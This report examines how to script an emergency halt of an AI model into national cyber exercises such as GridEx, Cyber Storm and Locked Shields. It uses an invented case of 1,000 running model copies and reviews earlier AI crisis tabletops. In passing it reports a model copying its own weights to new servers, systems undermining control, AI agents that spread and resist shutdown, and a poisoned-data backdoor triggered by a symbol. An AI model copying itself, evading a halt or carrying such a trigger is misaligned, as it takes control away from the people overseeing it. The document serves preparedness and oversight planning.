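# Scripting an emergency AI halt into a national cyber exercise

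## National cyber exercises and what an emergency AI halt is

A national cyber exercise is a rehearsal in which government agencies and companies respond, over hours or days, to an invented attack on computer networks. The best known include GridEx, for the North American power grid, the US government's Cyber Storm, and Locked Shields, which a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia organises. Participants find out who calls whom, which plans work and where they have gaps, while mistakes do little harm.

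Suppose a duty official learns that an AI model may be acting outside the control of its developer, the company that trained it and sells access to it. The official has to work out whether the report is credible, who may order a stop, and whether the company can carry one out. Nobody involved has practised this. No national cyber exercise on the public record includes an AI halt, which is an emergency stop of a running AI model, a service built on it or the computers it runs on. One way to fill the gap is to write the halt into an existing exercise, the *host exercise*. Many of the ministries, regulators and network operators that would have to act in a real case already take part in such exercises.

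### How a large exercise runs

American planners mostly follow the method in the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). FEMA released this edition on 5 February 2020 to replace one from 2013, according to its *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020). The agency reviews the doctrine every six years or as needed, so a revision is about due, but the 2020 edition is still in use. In a June 2026 Federal Register notice (2026), FEMA asked only to extend the use of the programme's standard forms. It expects state, local and tribal governments to submit 471 responses a year, each taking about 31 hours.

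FEMA divides exercises into discussion-based and operations-based types. Discussion-based exercises include seminars, workshops, games and tabletop exercises. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario and the participants explain what they would do. An *executive tabletop* is a version for senior officials and company heads. In an operations-based exercise, people act in real time. They send the messages, open the crisis centre and follow the written procedure. The simplest operations-based exercise is a drill, which tests a single function in one organisation. A functional exercise tests several functions together but usually only simulates the movement of staff and equipment, while a full-scale exercise actually moves them.

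A tabletop can reveal that a minister believes a certain statute allows a halt order, but it takes an operations-based exercise to show whether the order reaches a night-shift engineer who knows what to do with it. Companies are unlikely to shut off a live commercial model for practice, so a functional exercise seems the best fit, with real telephone calls and paperwork around a simulated shutdown. A developer could add its own drill on a test copy.

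Planners set an exercise's objectives before they write its scenario. FEMA says each objective should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, the staff of an imaginary Central City must issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification. An objective for a halt could similarly require the developer's duty desk to confirm within 15 minutes that a shutdown order is genuine. There are up to five planning meetings. Planners settle the objectives in the first one or two, and FEMA advises against major changes at or after the last. Anyone who wants an AI halt in a host exercise therefore has to join the planning early.

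The planners then write down the *ground truth*, the details of the scenario that must stay the same for everyone throughout. For an AI halt, the ground truth would contain the facts that the players have to discover, such as what the model did, how many copies of it are running and where.

Planners use the ground truth to write the *master scenario events list*, the timed script of the exercise. Most entries are *injects*, which are pieces of news, data or instruction that the staff give to players at a set time. Each entry records the scenario time, supposed sender, recipient, means of delivery, message, expected response and the objective it serves. In an invented example, a cloud company's security desk telephones the national cyber agency at 10:20 to report that a customer's AI system has opened 40 accounts nobody asked for. The planners expect the agency to call the developer. If the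 agency does nothing, the staff can send a contingency inject, a prepared message that gives it another chance to respond. If it acts earlier than scripted, they note the time and let play continue.

*Controllers* deliver the injects and keep play on course. Some sit in a simulation cell and play the organisations missing from the exercise, which could well include a foreign government or the AI developer. In large exercises most participants stay at their own desks, which is called *distributed play*. *Cyber Storm*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists over 100 organisations and more than 1,200 registered players in the 2016 round. With so many players, FEMA's rule that every message must carry an exercise marking is worth following carefully, because a stray order to shut down a named company's model could do real harm if somebody took it for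 genuine.

*Evaluators* watch what the players do, record it and rate it against the objectives. Their guide breaks each capability into a task, a size and a time limit, as in "stop the model on two clouds within an hour". Straight after play, the players discuss what went well and badly in a group session called the hotwash. The evaluators then reconstruct events from several sources, look for the root cause of each failure and draft the *after-action report*, which includes an improvement plan that assigns every corrective action an owner and a deadline. For a procedure that nobody has tried, this plan may be the exercise's most useful product.

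### Models, weights and agents

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called *model weights*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly companies should release advanced models, describes these as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Running a model is called *inference*. A server loads the weights into the memory of its chips, takes in a request and computes the reply piece by piece. A large service uses many servers, each with its own loaded copy, so the model that an official wants to stop may be thousands of separate processes in several countries. Stopping inference leaves the weights file on the disk. This allows a *restart*, the conditional and staged return of the system to service, but it also allows anyone else with the file to start the model again.

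The developer of an *open-weight* model has published the model file, so other people can download, reuse and modify it, and the developer cannot recall their copies. A halt order to the developer could shut down its own service but would not stop the downloaded copies.

An AI *agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. Software passes the model's output to a tool and feeds the result back to the model to produce the next step. This loop can run for hours without a person approving each action. How much damage an agent could do depends heavily on where it is installed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, points to the importance of the systems an agent touches, the channels through which it can reach the world,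 and the actions it has permission to take. An agent with access to cloud computing might start new servers or copy model weights out of the company, which a customer-service chatbot has no way to do.

### What loss of control means

Many later writers use the same report's definition of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues say it occurs when nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or several of them, any longer, and people either cannot get control back or could do so only at an extreme cost.

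This definition is strict, and it describes an outcome. In the first hour of an incident, officials cannot know how difficult it will be to regain control, because they will find out only by responding. If an early halt works, the event may never meet the definition. A realistic script therefore has to begin with a suspected loss of control, and the players must decide whether to order a halt before anyone can say whether the definition applies.

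*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a somewhat looser test of whether there is "no clear path to regaining control". It covers both systems that actively undermine the people in charge of them and people who passively hand over control. An emergency order does little to stop passive loss of control, which could take years and would offer no obvious moment to intervene. Active loss of control, in which a system works against attempts to correct it, suits an exercise of a few days.

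Researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of it, although in one laboratory study a model had copied what researchers presented as its own code and weights to new servers. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* pointed to evidence that current systems use their limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible. It still supported continued monitoring, on the ground that clearer concepts and better measurement reduce the risks of both overreaction and inaction. An exercise can also reduce both risks, provided the script lets players conclude that the evidence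 does not justify a halt.

### Four things a halt can mean

The instruction "shut it down" can mean any of four different acts, each at a different *interruption site* (the place where somebody applies the halt).

| The order | What stops | What can go on running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one user's access | One customer's account and the agents that run through it | The model for everybody else, and for the same person under another account |
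| Stop a service | One product built on the model, such as a coding agent | Other products that use the same model |
| Stop every running copy of a model | All inference with one set of weights, wherever it takes place | Other models; the stored file also survives, ready for use |
| Stop computers | Servers or chips, or the power supply to them | The same model on machines elsewhere |

Developers routinely close individual accounts, which affects almost nobody else. Stopping a service hurts paying customers, but one company still makes the decision. Most people probably picture an emergency halt as stopping every running copy, which is the hardest measure to confirm because it requires knowing where all the copies are. An order to stop the computers works regardless of what the software does, but it is the least selective measure because a shared data centre also runs plenty of work unrelated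 to the model.

If a minister says "stop the model" and an engineer closes one service, both may believe they have done their job. An exercise should reveal that misunderstanding, so its planners have to specify which action each inject and objective refers to.

### How a halt differs from ordinary cyber response

Cyber defenders spend most of their effort keeping services running. When they switch something off, they do it so that the rest can keep working, as when a hospital disconnects machines infected with ransomware. In an AI halt, the authorities turn off the service itself. It may be working perfectly as far as its customers can tell, and the company that owns it may dispute the need to halt it.

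*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) maps the response to loss of control onto the incident cycle of the US standards agency NIST, in which responders detect the problem, verify it, contain it, remove the threat and recover. The stages are similar to those of an ordinary cyber incident, but containment differs. For Gruetzemacher, it means cutting an AI system off from the infrastructure it needs, above all data centres, networks and electricity, and the harm this causes rises steeply with its scale. The mildest of his three classes of measure includes targeted isolation and automated kill switches. The middle class includes shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. The most severe class is the deliberate shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. The four acts in the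 table belong mostly to the lower two classes, though cutting the power to a large data centre comes closer to the most severe.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise them, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the response. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. For adversarial cases, he recommends measures that officials authorise and escalate step by step. The distinction is sensible, but the people on duty may not know which case they face, and a quick reset would be a mistake if the system is adapting to them.

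Recovery is also different from recovery after an ordinary intrusion, when a company can often rebuild its systems from a clean backup. If the fault is in the model weights, restoring a backup of the same weights also restores the fault. Gruetzemacher argues that responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise they end up back where they started. An exercise therefore cannot end when the model stops, because somebody still has to decide the conditions for restarting it.

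### The Alder case

The Alder case, including the company and its agent model, is invented. Of every 1,000 running copies of the model, 700 run on Alder's own service. Alder's customers run another 200 in the data centres of two cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The remaining 100 run on machines that none of these firms controls. Closing one customer's account on Alder's service stops only the copies working for that customer. Alder can stop all 700 on its own by closing the whole service. To stop 900, the authorities also need either both cloud companies or the customers themselves to act, and those customers may have no contract that provides for such a request. An order to switch off computers at the two cloud companies would stop the same 200 copies, along with other tenants' work on those machines. No order to Alder or either cloud company would stop the last 100, which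 someone would first have to find.

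## Where a halt would fit in GridEx, Cyber Storm and Locked Shields

GridEx, Cyber Storm and Locked Shields could each rehearse a different part of stopping Alder's model. GridEx involves the companies that supply data centres with electricity, and executives who might have to agree to cut it off. Cyber Storm brings together federal agencies, states and companies that rent cloud computing. Locked Shields provides simulated networks on which a team could find running copies of a model and stop them.

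### GridEx

The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which circulates threat warnings among power companies, has run GridEx every two years since 2011. E-ISAC is part of NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. The most recent round, GridEx VIII, had distributed play on 18 and 19 November 2025 and an executive tabletop on 20 November. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the public-power trade association APPA (2025). Gas, water and telecommunications companies joined the electric utilities.

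The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. Utility Dive reported that in one episode, drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear power station. The scenario also included a sporting event and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026).

Distributed play varies a good deal from place to place because planners in each organisation adapt a core scenario written by E-ISAC. *GridEx Planning* (Sythe, 2025), a briefing for those planners, described many overlapping exercises, each using its own version of the scenario and coordinating with others in its region. Organisations could choose a full-scale exercise, a smaller functional one called GridEx in a Box, or a one-day tabletop that one person could run. A utility with large data centres nearby could therefore include an AI halt while one in a farming district left it out.

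The executive tabletop is invitation-only and focuses on strategy and policy. Seventy-five organisations attended in 2023. Security Management's *Mass Emergency Planning Exercise Tests Resilience to Coordinated Converged Attacks* describes the scenario, in which attackers compromised software that operators use to monitor and control the grid, communications failed over large areas, and damage to substations in Louisiana and Texas cut power to important gas hubs. Afterwards, E-ISAC recommended that the industry prepare for government requests that conflict with its own priorities for restoring power. An instruction to keep power off at a data centre while its owner demands electricity would be such a request.

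The tabletop is the best place in GridEx for a halt. Its AI storyline could begin partway through the invented Alder case, after Alder has closed its own service. The two cloud companies say they need several hours to find the 200 copies in their data centres. To decide whether the government should ask the utilities to cut the power now, the executives would have to weigh the certain damage to other tenants against the benefit of a halt that would still miss the last 100 copies.

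Distributed play could include a smaller part of the same scenario, in which a data-centre operator phones the grid control room to warn that it will shut down thousands of servers within the hour. PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, had its operators work on a simulator during GridEx VIII. A similar setup would let operators watch demand drop and respond, though the simulator would not show whether the AI model had stopped.

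Planners who want any of this have to start early. E-ISAC held its midterm planning meeting for GridEx VIII on 25 February 2025, almost nine months before play, and trained planners to use the master scenario events list a month later. Local calendars leave more time. PJM's schedule, given in *2025 NERC GridEx VIII* (Figuli, 2025), had a kick-off meeting on 29 May, discussions of individual injects from July to September, a deadline for injects on 5 September and a freeze on 30 September. A local storyline could therefore arrive about ten weeks before play, but not after the freeze, seven weeks before. There was also a deadline for the simulator, because participants took a snapshot of the grid on 4 September and had to tell PJM about any changes they wanted to it.

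NERC released its report on GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026. According to APPA (2026), it includes planned improvements for GridEx IX in 2027. If E-ISAC keeps to the same calendar, the midterm meeting will fall in February 2027, so anyone who wants a halt in the core scenario has less than three months to argue for it.

### Cyber Storm

CISA runs Cyber Storm, which Congress has authorised as the National Cyber Exercise. It began in 2006 and takes place roughly every two years. Cyber Storm VIII, in March 2022, dealt with ransomware and stolen data in office networks and industrial control systems, according to CISA (2022).

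The ninth Cyber Storm, in April 2024, was a three-day functional exercise with over 2,200 participants from more than 200 organisations. They included 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states, 11 partner nations, and private companies from 12 infrastructure sectors. Players stayed at their workplaces while controllers ran the exercise from CISA's headquarters in Virginia. CISA's after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), describes a fictional group called the NS9 Snakes, which exploited misconfigured cloud accounts to break into companies, especially in food and agriculture.

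This scenario is close to part of the Alder case. Many cloud customers in the exercise did not realise how little their provider could see of what they ran on its machines. Providers design their services that way to protect customers' privacy and security. Suppose the authorities ask two cloud companies to stop the 200 copies that Alder's customers run there. If those customers rent ordinary servers and load the model themselves, the cloud companies may not know which servers to stop. They could contact every likely customer, which takes time, or switch off a much larger group of machines. The 2024 findings make this inject easy to justify to CISA's planners, since it builds on a problem their own players ran into.

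In 2024 the federal players also assessed the severity of the incident together and activated, for exercise purposes only, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, the temporary body that coordinates the federal response to a major cyber incident. The halt belongs immediately after that step. By then the agencies would have shared their evidence, and the group would have to ask who can order Alder and the two cloud companies to act. The participants might struggle to answer, because CISA found that they did not understand the federal coordination arrangements well even for an ordinary cyberattack. An exercise could at least reveal whether the agencies agree on whom to call.

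CISA announced Cyber Storm X for autumn 2026, with 2,000 infrastructure owners and operators. The announcement, published in HSToday as *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, lists AI risks among the new challenges to critical infrastructure but does not describe the scenario. By early December there appeared to be no public account of the exercise, so it is unclear whether it took place or what scenario the players faced. The Cyber Storm IX report came out five months after the exercise, and a similar delay would put the Cyber Storm X report in spring 2027.

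A new storyline for Cyber Storm probably has to wait for the eleventh round, which would fall in 2028 if the series keeps its usual schedule. Planners should propose it at the first or second planning meeting, when objectives are set under FEMA's method. A supporting event before the main exercise would be an easier way to start. The ninth round had six, including a tabletop for the food sector, which earlier rounds had neglected. Thirty private food and agriculture organisations took part in the main exercise. CISA could involve AI developers in much the same way.

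### Locked Shields

In Locked Shields, teams defend working computer systems against an attacking team in real time. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) has organised it annually since 2010. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports that more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part in the 2026 round, divided into 16 teams. Each team helped a fictional ally, Berylia, protect power grids, 5G networks, military systems and, for the first time, an election system. They faced about 8,000 attacks over two days. The teams also had to handle legal questions, public communications and national-level decisions.

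The SANS Institute (2026), a training company that built the power-plant part of the exercise, describes the players as almost all military. But in *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, Rozouvan (2026) reports a CCDCOE representative saying that they generally come from the military, government and private sector. Either way, most players probably have little to do with ordering or carrying out a halt in their own countries.

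Locked Shields is useful because of its simulated networks. Amazon's cloud division hosted more than half of the exercise's virtual machines, according to AWS (2026), and SANS added 69 physical industrial control devices to represent power generation. The organisers could install a harmless program that behaves like an AI agent, or a small open-weight model cut off from the internet.

A version of the Alder case, reduced to ten copies per team, shows how this might work. The organisers place seven copies on a central service, two on rented cloud machines and one on a machine missing from the team's inventory. Berylia's government, played by controllers, orders the team to stop every copy and report when it has finished. The organisers know where all ten are, so they can check a team's report of success, which officials could not easily do in a real incident. Defenders already have to look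 for things attackers hide. In 2026, the attacking team disguised its command traffic with more than 100 deployments of an Amazon content-delivery service.

The exercise's resets and scoring could spoil such a test. SANS restores its equipment to a known state overnight, and if the organisers reset the AI service in the same way, copies that a team stopped on the first day would be running again the next morning. The halt order and the final check should therefore take place on the same day. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) mentions a new scoring system that rewards collaboration and resilience. If teams also earn points for keeping services available, those that obey a halt order will lose points unless the organisers exempt the AI service.

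CCDCOE adds something new to Locked Shields every year, so an AI service would fit. In 2025 it introduced cloud infrastructure, injects about quantum computing and storylines involving AI. However, a new service would have to be ready before the players arrive. Dynatrace's *Inside Locked Shields 2026* (2026) mentions a Partners' Run in March. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), players then had from 13 to 21 April to familiarise themselves with the environment before play on 22 and 23 April. March is probably the last chance to test a new service, so its builders would need to start months earlier. A written inject that needs no new software could be added later.

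### What each exercise could test

| | GridEx | Cyber Storm | Locked Shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are ministers or their deputies present? | Senior officials and company heads attend the tabletop; it is unclear how often ministers do | Senior leaders of participating organisations play; it is unclear whether they include ministers' deputies | Teams practise national-level decisions, but most players are cyber defenders |
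| Do cloud companies and AI developers play? | Telecoms companies do; planners would probably have to recruit AI developers | Cloud providers contributed to the 2024 findings; planners would probably have to recruit AI developers | Amazon and Microsoft help to build or host the exercise |
| Can staff simulate a halt technically? | They can simulate its effect on the grid, but not on the model | Only through messages and simulated consequences | Yes, on closed networks |
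| How late can planners add a storyline? | About nine months before play for the core scenario, and ten weeks for a local inject | Probably by the second planning meeting | About a month before play at the very latest for new software |
| When is the next round? | 2027 | Probably 2028 | Probably spring 2027 |

None of the three exercises currently brings together a minister, a developer's duty engineer and the cloud companies in a setting where the engineer could carry out a simulated order. Cyber Storm is the closest, because it includes the federal agencies and has an established focus on cloud computing, but the next opportunity is a long way off. GridEx IX is sooner and reaches more senior people, but it will always focus mainly on electricity. Locked Shields could help show whether technicians can find every copy of the AI, but very little about whether a real government would order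 the search.

### Adding to a host or building a separate exercise

A purpose-built exercise would let planners invite the AI developers first, choose a date that suits them and spend the whole time on the halt. There are plenty of precedents on other subjects. In July 2026, members of Congress discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure during a Taiwan crisis (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Axios' *Major companies put U.S. cyber defenses to the test in simulated attack* (2024) describes an exercise among companies from three sectors in which federal officials played themselves. Organisations have also held separate tabletops about AI crises.

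A separate national exercise takes a great deal of work. The U.S. Army's *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense* (2026) reports more than a year of planning and 300 support staff for a single exercise built around an attack on the power system. An existing exercise already has controllers, evaluators, simulated news and social media, and a list of people who have agreed to take part. Many of them have reasons to attend that have nothing to do with AI. Utilities can use GridEx to meet a requirement to test their incident response plans at least every 15 months (Graham, *GridEx VIII*, 2025), and PJM offered its operators up to about 16 hours of continuing education credit.

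The host's authority also matters after the exercise ends. The GridEx VII tabletop participants met again the following March and agreed on the recommendations, according to Daily Energy Insider. E-ISAC's Jesse Sythe, who runs GridEx, says on ArmorText's podcast *From Simulation to Application* that GridEx VII also led to a six-month project on how industry leaders could stay in touch if telephone and internet services failed. Sythe has an interest in presenting GridEx well, but a separate AI exercise would still have to build that kind of follow-up from scratch.

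GridEx VIII also exposed a legal problem similar to the one a halt would raise. Participants said different government agencies gave them different guidance on which laws apply to detecting drones and which technologies they may use. NERC told Utility Dive that, in practice, utilities deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, which is often too late. NERC asked the US and Canadian governments to clarify the rules. A company ordered to stop an AI model might be just as unsure of its legal position, and it would be better to find that out in an exercise.

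Organisers will object that their exercise is already full. GridEx VIII had to fit drones, military threats and cyberattacks into two days, and every added storyline takes attention from something that participants came to practise. In Cyber Storm, the halt could serve an existing objective. One of the four objectives of the 2024 round was to clarify roles and responsibilities in a significant cyber event, which would include who can stop Alder's model. Evaluators would still need separate measures for the halt, and somebody would have to write and staff the injects. The people who propose the storyline should offer to do that work.

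A more serious difficulty for GridEx is that people in the electricity industry may see a runaway AI agent as a problem for software companies and be unwilling to give up time for it. Sythe begins each design by asking them what keeps them awake at night, and they may not mention AI. The best argument for including a halt is that data centres are very large customers, and their sudden shutdown affects the grid within minutes. Before GridEx VIII, Sythe said that its designers were starting to explore what would happen to utilities and other sectors if something disrupted data centres. A proposal that begins with the loss of a data centre and later reveals an AI halt as the cause will probably be better received than one that begins with AI.

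GridEx also included an unfamiliar threat in 2017, when its designers added a pandemic. Sythe, who then worked for a utility, remembers people dismissing it as "the exercise flu". Many organisations discovered that their pandemic plan was inadequate or that they had none. Sythe believes the exercise helped the industry when a real pandemic arrived, which is plausible, though he offers no measurement. The case shows that a host can find a serious gap even with a storyline that many players think is far-fetched.

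The halt could also become a side plot. A control room dealing with gunfire at a substation may reasonably ignore a message about an AI company, and evaluators would learn only that people put the substation first. Running the halt solely in the executive tabletop largely avoids this, because everyone in the room has to discuss the same decision. It also means hundreds of local planners don't have to change their scripts. However, it doesn't test whether the order would reach an engineer who could act on it. Alder could partly make up for this by running a drill on a test copy of its model during the same week, with a controller relaying the executives' decision to Alder's duty desk.

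A second remedy is to offer the halt as an optional package. GridEx in a Box already gives small planning teams a short events list and ready-made injects to choose from, and utilities can use it between rounds. A similar package on AI might contain a warning from a data centre, a disputed government request and a false report that the model has stopped. Utilities with no large data centres could ignore it.

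On balance, it makes sense to run the main test inside a host exercise and prepare for it with a small separate tabletop. The tabletop would involve one developer, two cloud companies and the agencies that might give the order. It would catch basic failures, such as an outdated phone number or a contract that nobody has read, before they waste the time of several hundred people. If a government thinks it may need to halt a model within the next few months, it should hold the tabletop now, without waiting for a host exercise.

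For the United States, the GridEx IX executive tabletop in 2027 looks like the most practical place for a first decision on a halt, with Cyber Storm following when its next planning cycle opens. Countries that take part in Locked Shields could propose the ten-copy test separately, since it depends on neither American exercise. E-ISAC's designers will want to know what the AI storyline adds, since they could script the loss of a data centre without it. The best reply is that a halt changes the restart, because utilities might have to refuse a customer who is ready to reconnect, whereas everyone wants the power back after an ordinary failure.

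## What earlier AI crisis exercises tested

There are many precedents for the small tabletop exercise that should come before a full one. Since 2024, governments, think tanks and AI companies have talked through fictional AI emergencies, and some participants recommended a shutdown. No public account describes anyone in an exercise ordering a developer to stop a model and an engineer then trying to do it.

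### Attacks on AI systems

On 13 June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to discuss a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. CISA named OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency among the participants. A second exercise added infrastructure companies building AI into their operations. Participants tried out a draft of CISA's playbook on how government and companies should work together in such an incident.

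CISA has published the first scenario and lists its main objectives on the web page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The players had to explore how to share information about an incident, examine how companies respond when it unfolds in stages, look for weaknesses in both sides' response plans, and assess what government, industry and foreign partners need from one another. None of the objectives covers who can demand that a model be switched off, how long this would take, or how an outsider would check that it had happened, although a company explaining its procedures may well have mentioned switching one off. To use the scenario for a halt, planners would need to add a point at which an agency asks the developer to stop the model and the developer has to answer.

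The exercise helped CISA and the companies work out whom to contact about an AI incident, according to Clayton Romans, a CISA official quoted in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Officials would need those contacts to deliver a halt order. But the security specialists who attend such events may have no authority to close a commercial service, so planners still need to find out who does.

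In *Thoughts*, Lucas, who appears to have taken part in the exercise, praised it but found "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. Companies may already have channels for sharing information but not use them because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. The others present can include a company's competitors, customers and suppliers. In the invented Alder case, the company might not want to admit in front of its rivals that it cannot reach some copies of its model. Planners could test this by letting Alder choose between reporting to the whole group and telephoning one agency privately.

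Lucas also doubts that AI incidents need special treatment, because each industry can probably adapt its existing procedures. This is reasonable for most attacks on AI systems but less convincing for a halt, which the system's owner may resist.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran an AI crisis exercise at the AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025. Its briefing for facilitators, *AI & Cyber* (2025), describes two crises that begin with the same AI supplier. Criminals exploit a flaw in the supplier's open-source office assistant to steal confidential documents from a finance company. Meanwhile, state-backed attackers have tampered with the training data of the supplier's video surveillance model, which a fictional airport uses. When the cameras pick up a certain symbol, the model malfunctions, and the airport eventually evacuates because of a false alarm.

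The French storyline contains no order to stop either model, but one would be easy to add. Players would then see how differently the same order works for two products from the same company. The supplier could help the airport disconnect the surveillance model within the hour, but it could do much less about downloaded copies of the office assistant.

### Loss of control

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, gives a detailed account of an exercise about AI agents that nobody controls. The exercise ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played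 the National Security Advisor.

In the first turn, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems for water and power. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks came in from around the world. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking control of factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

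The players' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the response would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so the players thought it very important to identify the attacker quickly.

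They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses, although isolating a data centre could harm its other customers. The idea is still useful for a halt because it would let officials take a limited step before they have established who was to blame.

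In all four runs, players questioned whether the United States could shut down computer-controlled machines on a wide scale. They would have preferred to stop only the most dangerous ones, but they did not know which these were or how to coordinate with the companies that made and operated them, some of which would be abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since a compromised robot might not respond to a shutdown command. Players in two runs worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

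Once the players knew about the AI agents, every group wanted to attack them. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks needed to organise an attack. The same problem could arise in a much smaller incident. If Alder's staff use the company's own model to sort their email, an emailed halt order would pass through the model they were being told to stop.

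Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public. At first they wanted to prevent panic, but after the second turn they also had to consider that people might act on their own. Some players thought the threat was serious enough for civilians to help, possibly even by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could destroy equipment needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. Neither group reached a consensus on the role of civilians, though both agreed that the government would need effective messages. That is easy to agree on in a two-hour discussion, but a national exercise could make press officers write the first statement and decide whether to tell people to unplug anything.

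RAND's exercise tells us more about how officials think than about what companies can do. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts, and one run had only one official among its 12 players. RAND's breakdown has no category for company staff. The players recommended shutdowns to a president who was not in the room, and there was no company to receive an order, object to it or find that it could not comply. The players' doubts about a wide shutdown are plausible, but the exercise did not test them.

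The scenario also starts late for a halt. By the time the players know that AI agents are responsible, the agents have spread through networks worldwide, and closing the original developer's service would probably achieve little. The Alder case starts earlier, when Alder can still stop most of the copies by itself. That makes the decision harder in one respect, because the players would have to act on weaker evidence while the damage was still small.

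A simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, began at about that point. On 8 April 2025, at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab. They played US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments including China's. The scenario then added foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at any intellectual task).

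*Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) reports that teams had trouble deciding how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate and how to contain the threat. The organisers reported no decision on whether to stop the lab's model. The workshop included so many complications that it would be hard to tell which of them caused the difficulty. Planners would probably learn more from a first rehearsal of a halt if it kept to the ambiguous report and left China out.

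One participant, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. He may be right about a general manual, but a halt procedure can be much narrower, listing whom to call, exactly what to request and how to check the result.

That spring, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the think tank CIGI held a longer event, a full day on AI and national security with people from government, academia and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios, but presents its findings as preliminary.

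### Criminals, viruses and a government's favourite company

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In the scenario, criminals use a fictional model named FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials can put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, which the government has publicly backed and funded.

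The officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a more routine problem, and afterwards wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They had no reliable way to assess the model independently, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of oversight and harming a strategic asset. Their proposals for protecting vulnerable systems included restricting access to the model, which would have amounted to a partial halt.

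In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model with equivalent abilities and few safeguards, which removed the government's leverage over FlowGPT. A halt script could use the same twist, but if the open-weight model appears before the players have decided about the first model, they can easily use it as an excuse not to decide.

Shamir and colleagues also found that officials preferred to give specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk rather than issue broad warnings or say nothing. This partly answers the problem that divided the American groups. Before a halt, for instance, the government could tell hospitals that use the model when it will stop and what to do instead, then address the wider public afterwards.

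*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a RAND exercise with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. One of the main issues was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people trying to misuse them. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This seems sensible, because stopping a model does nothing about a virus that is already spreading. A threat that continues only as long as the model runs is better suited to a first halt exercise.

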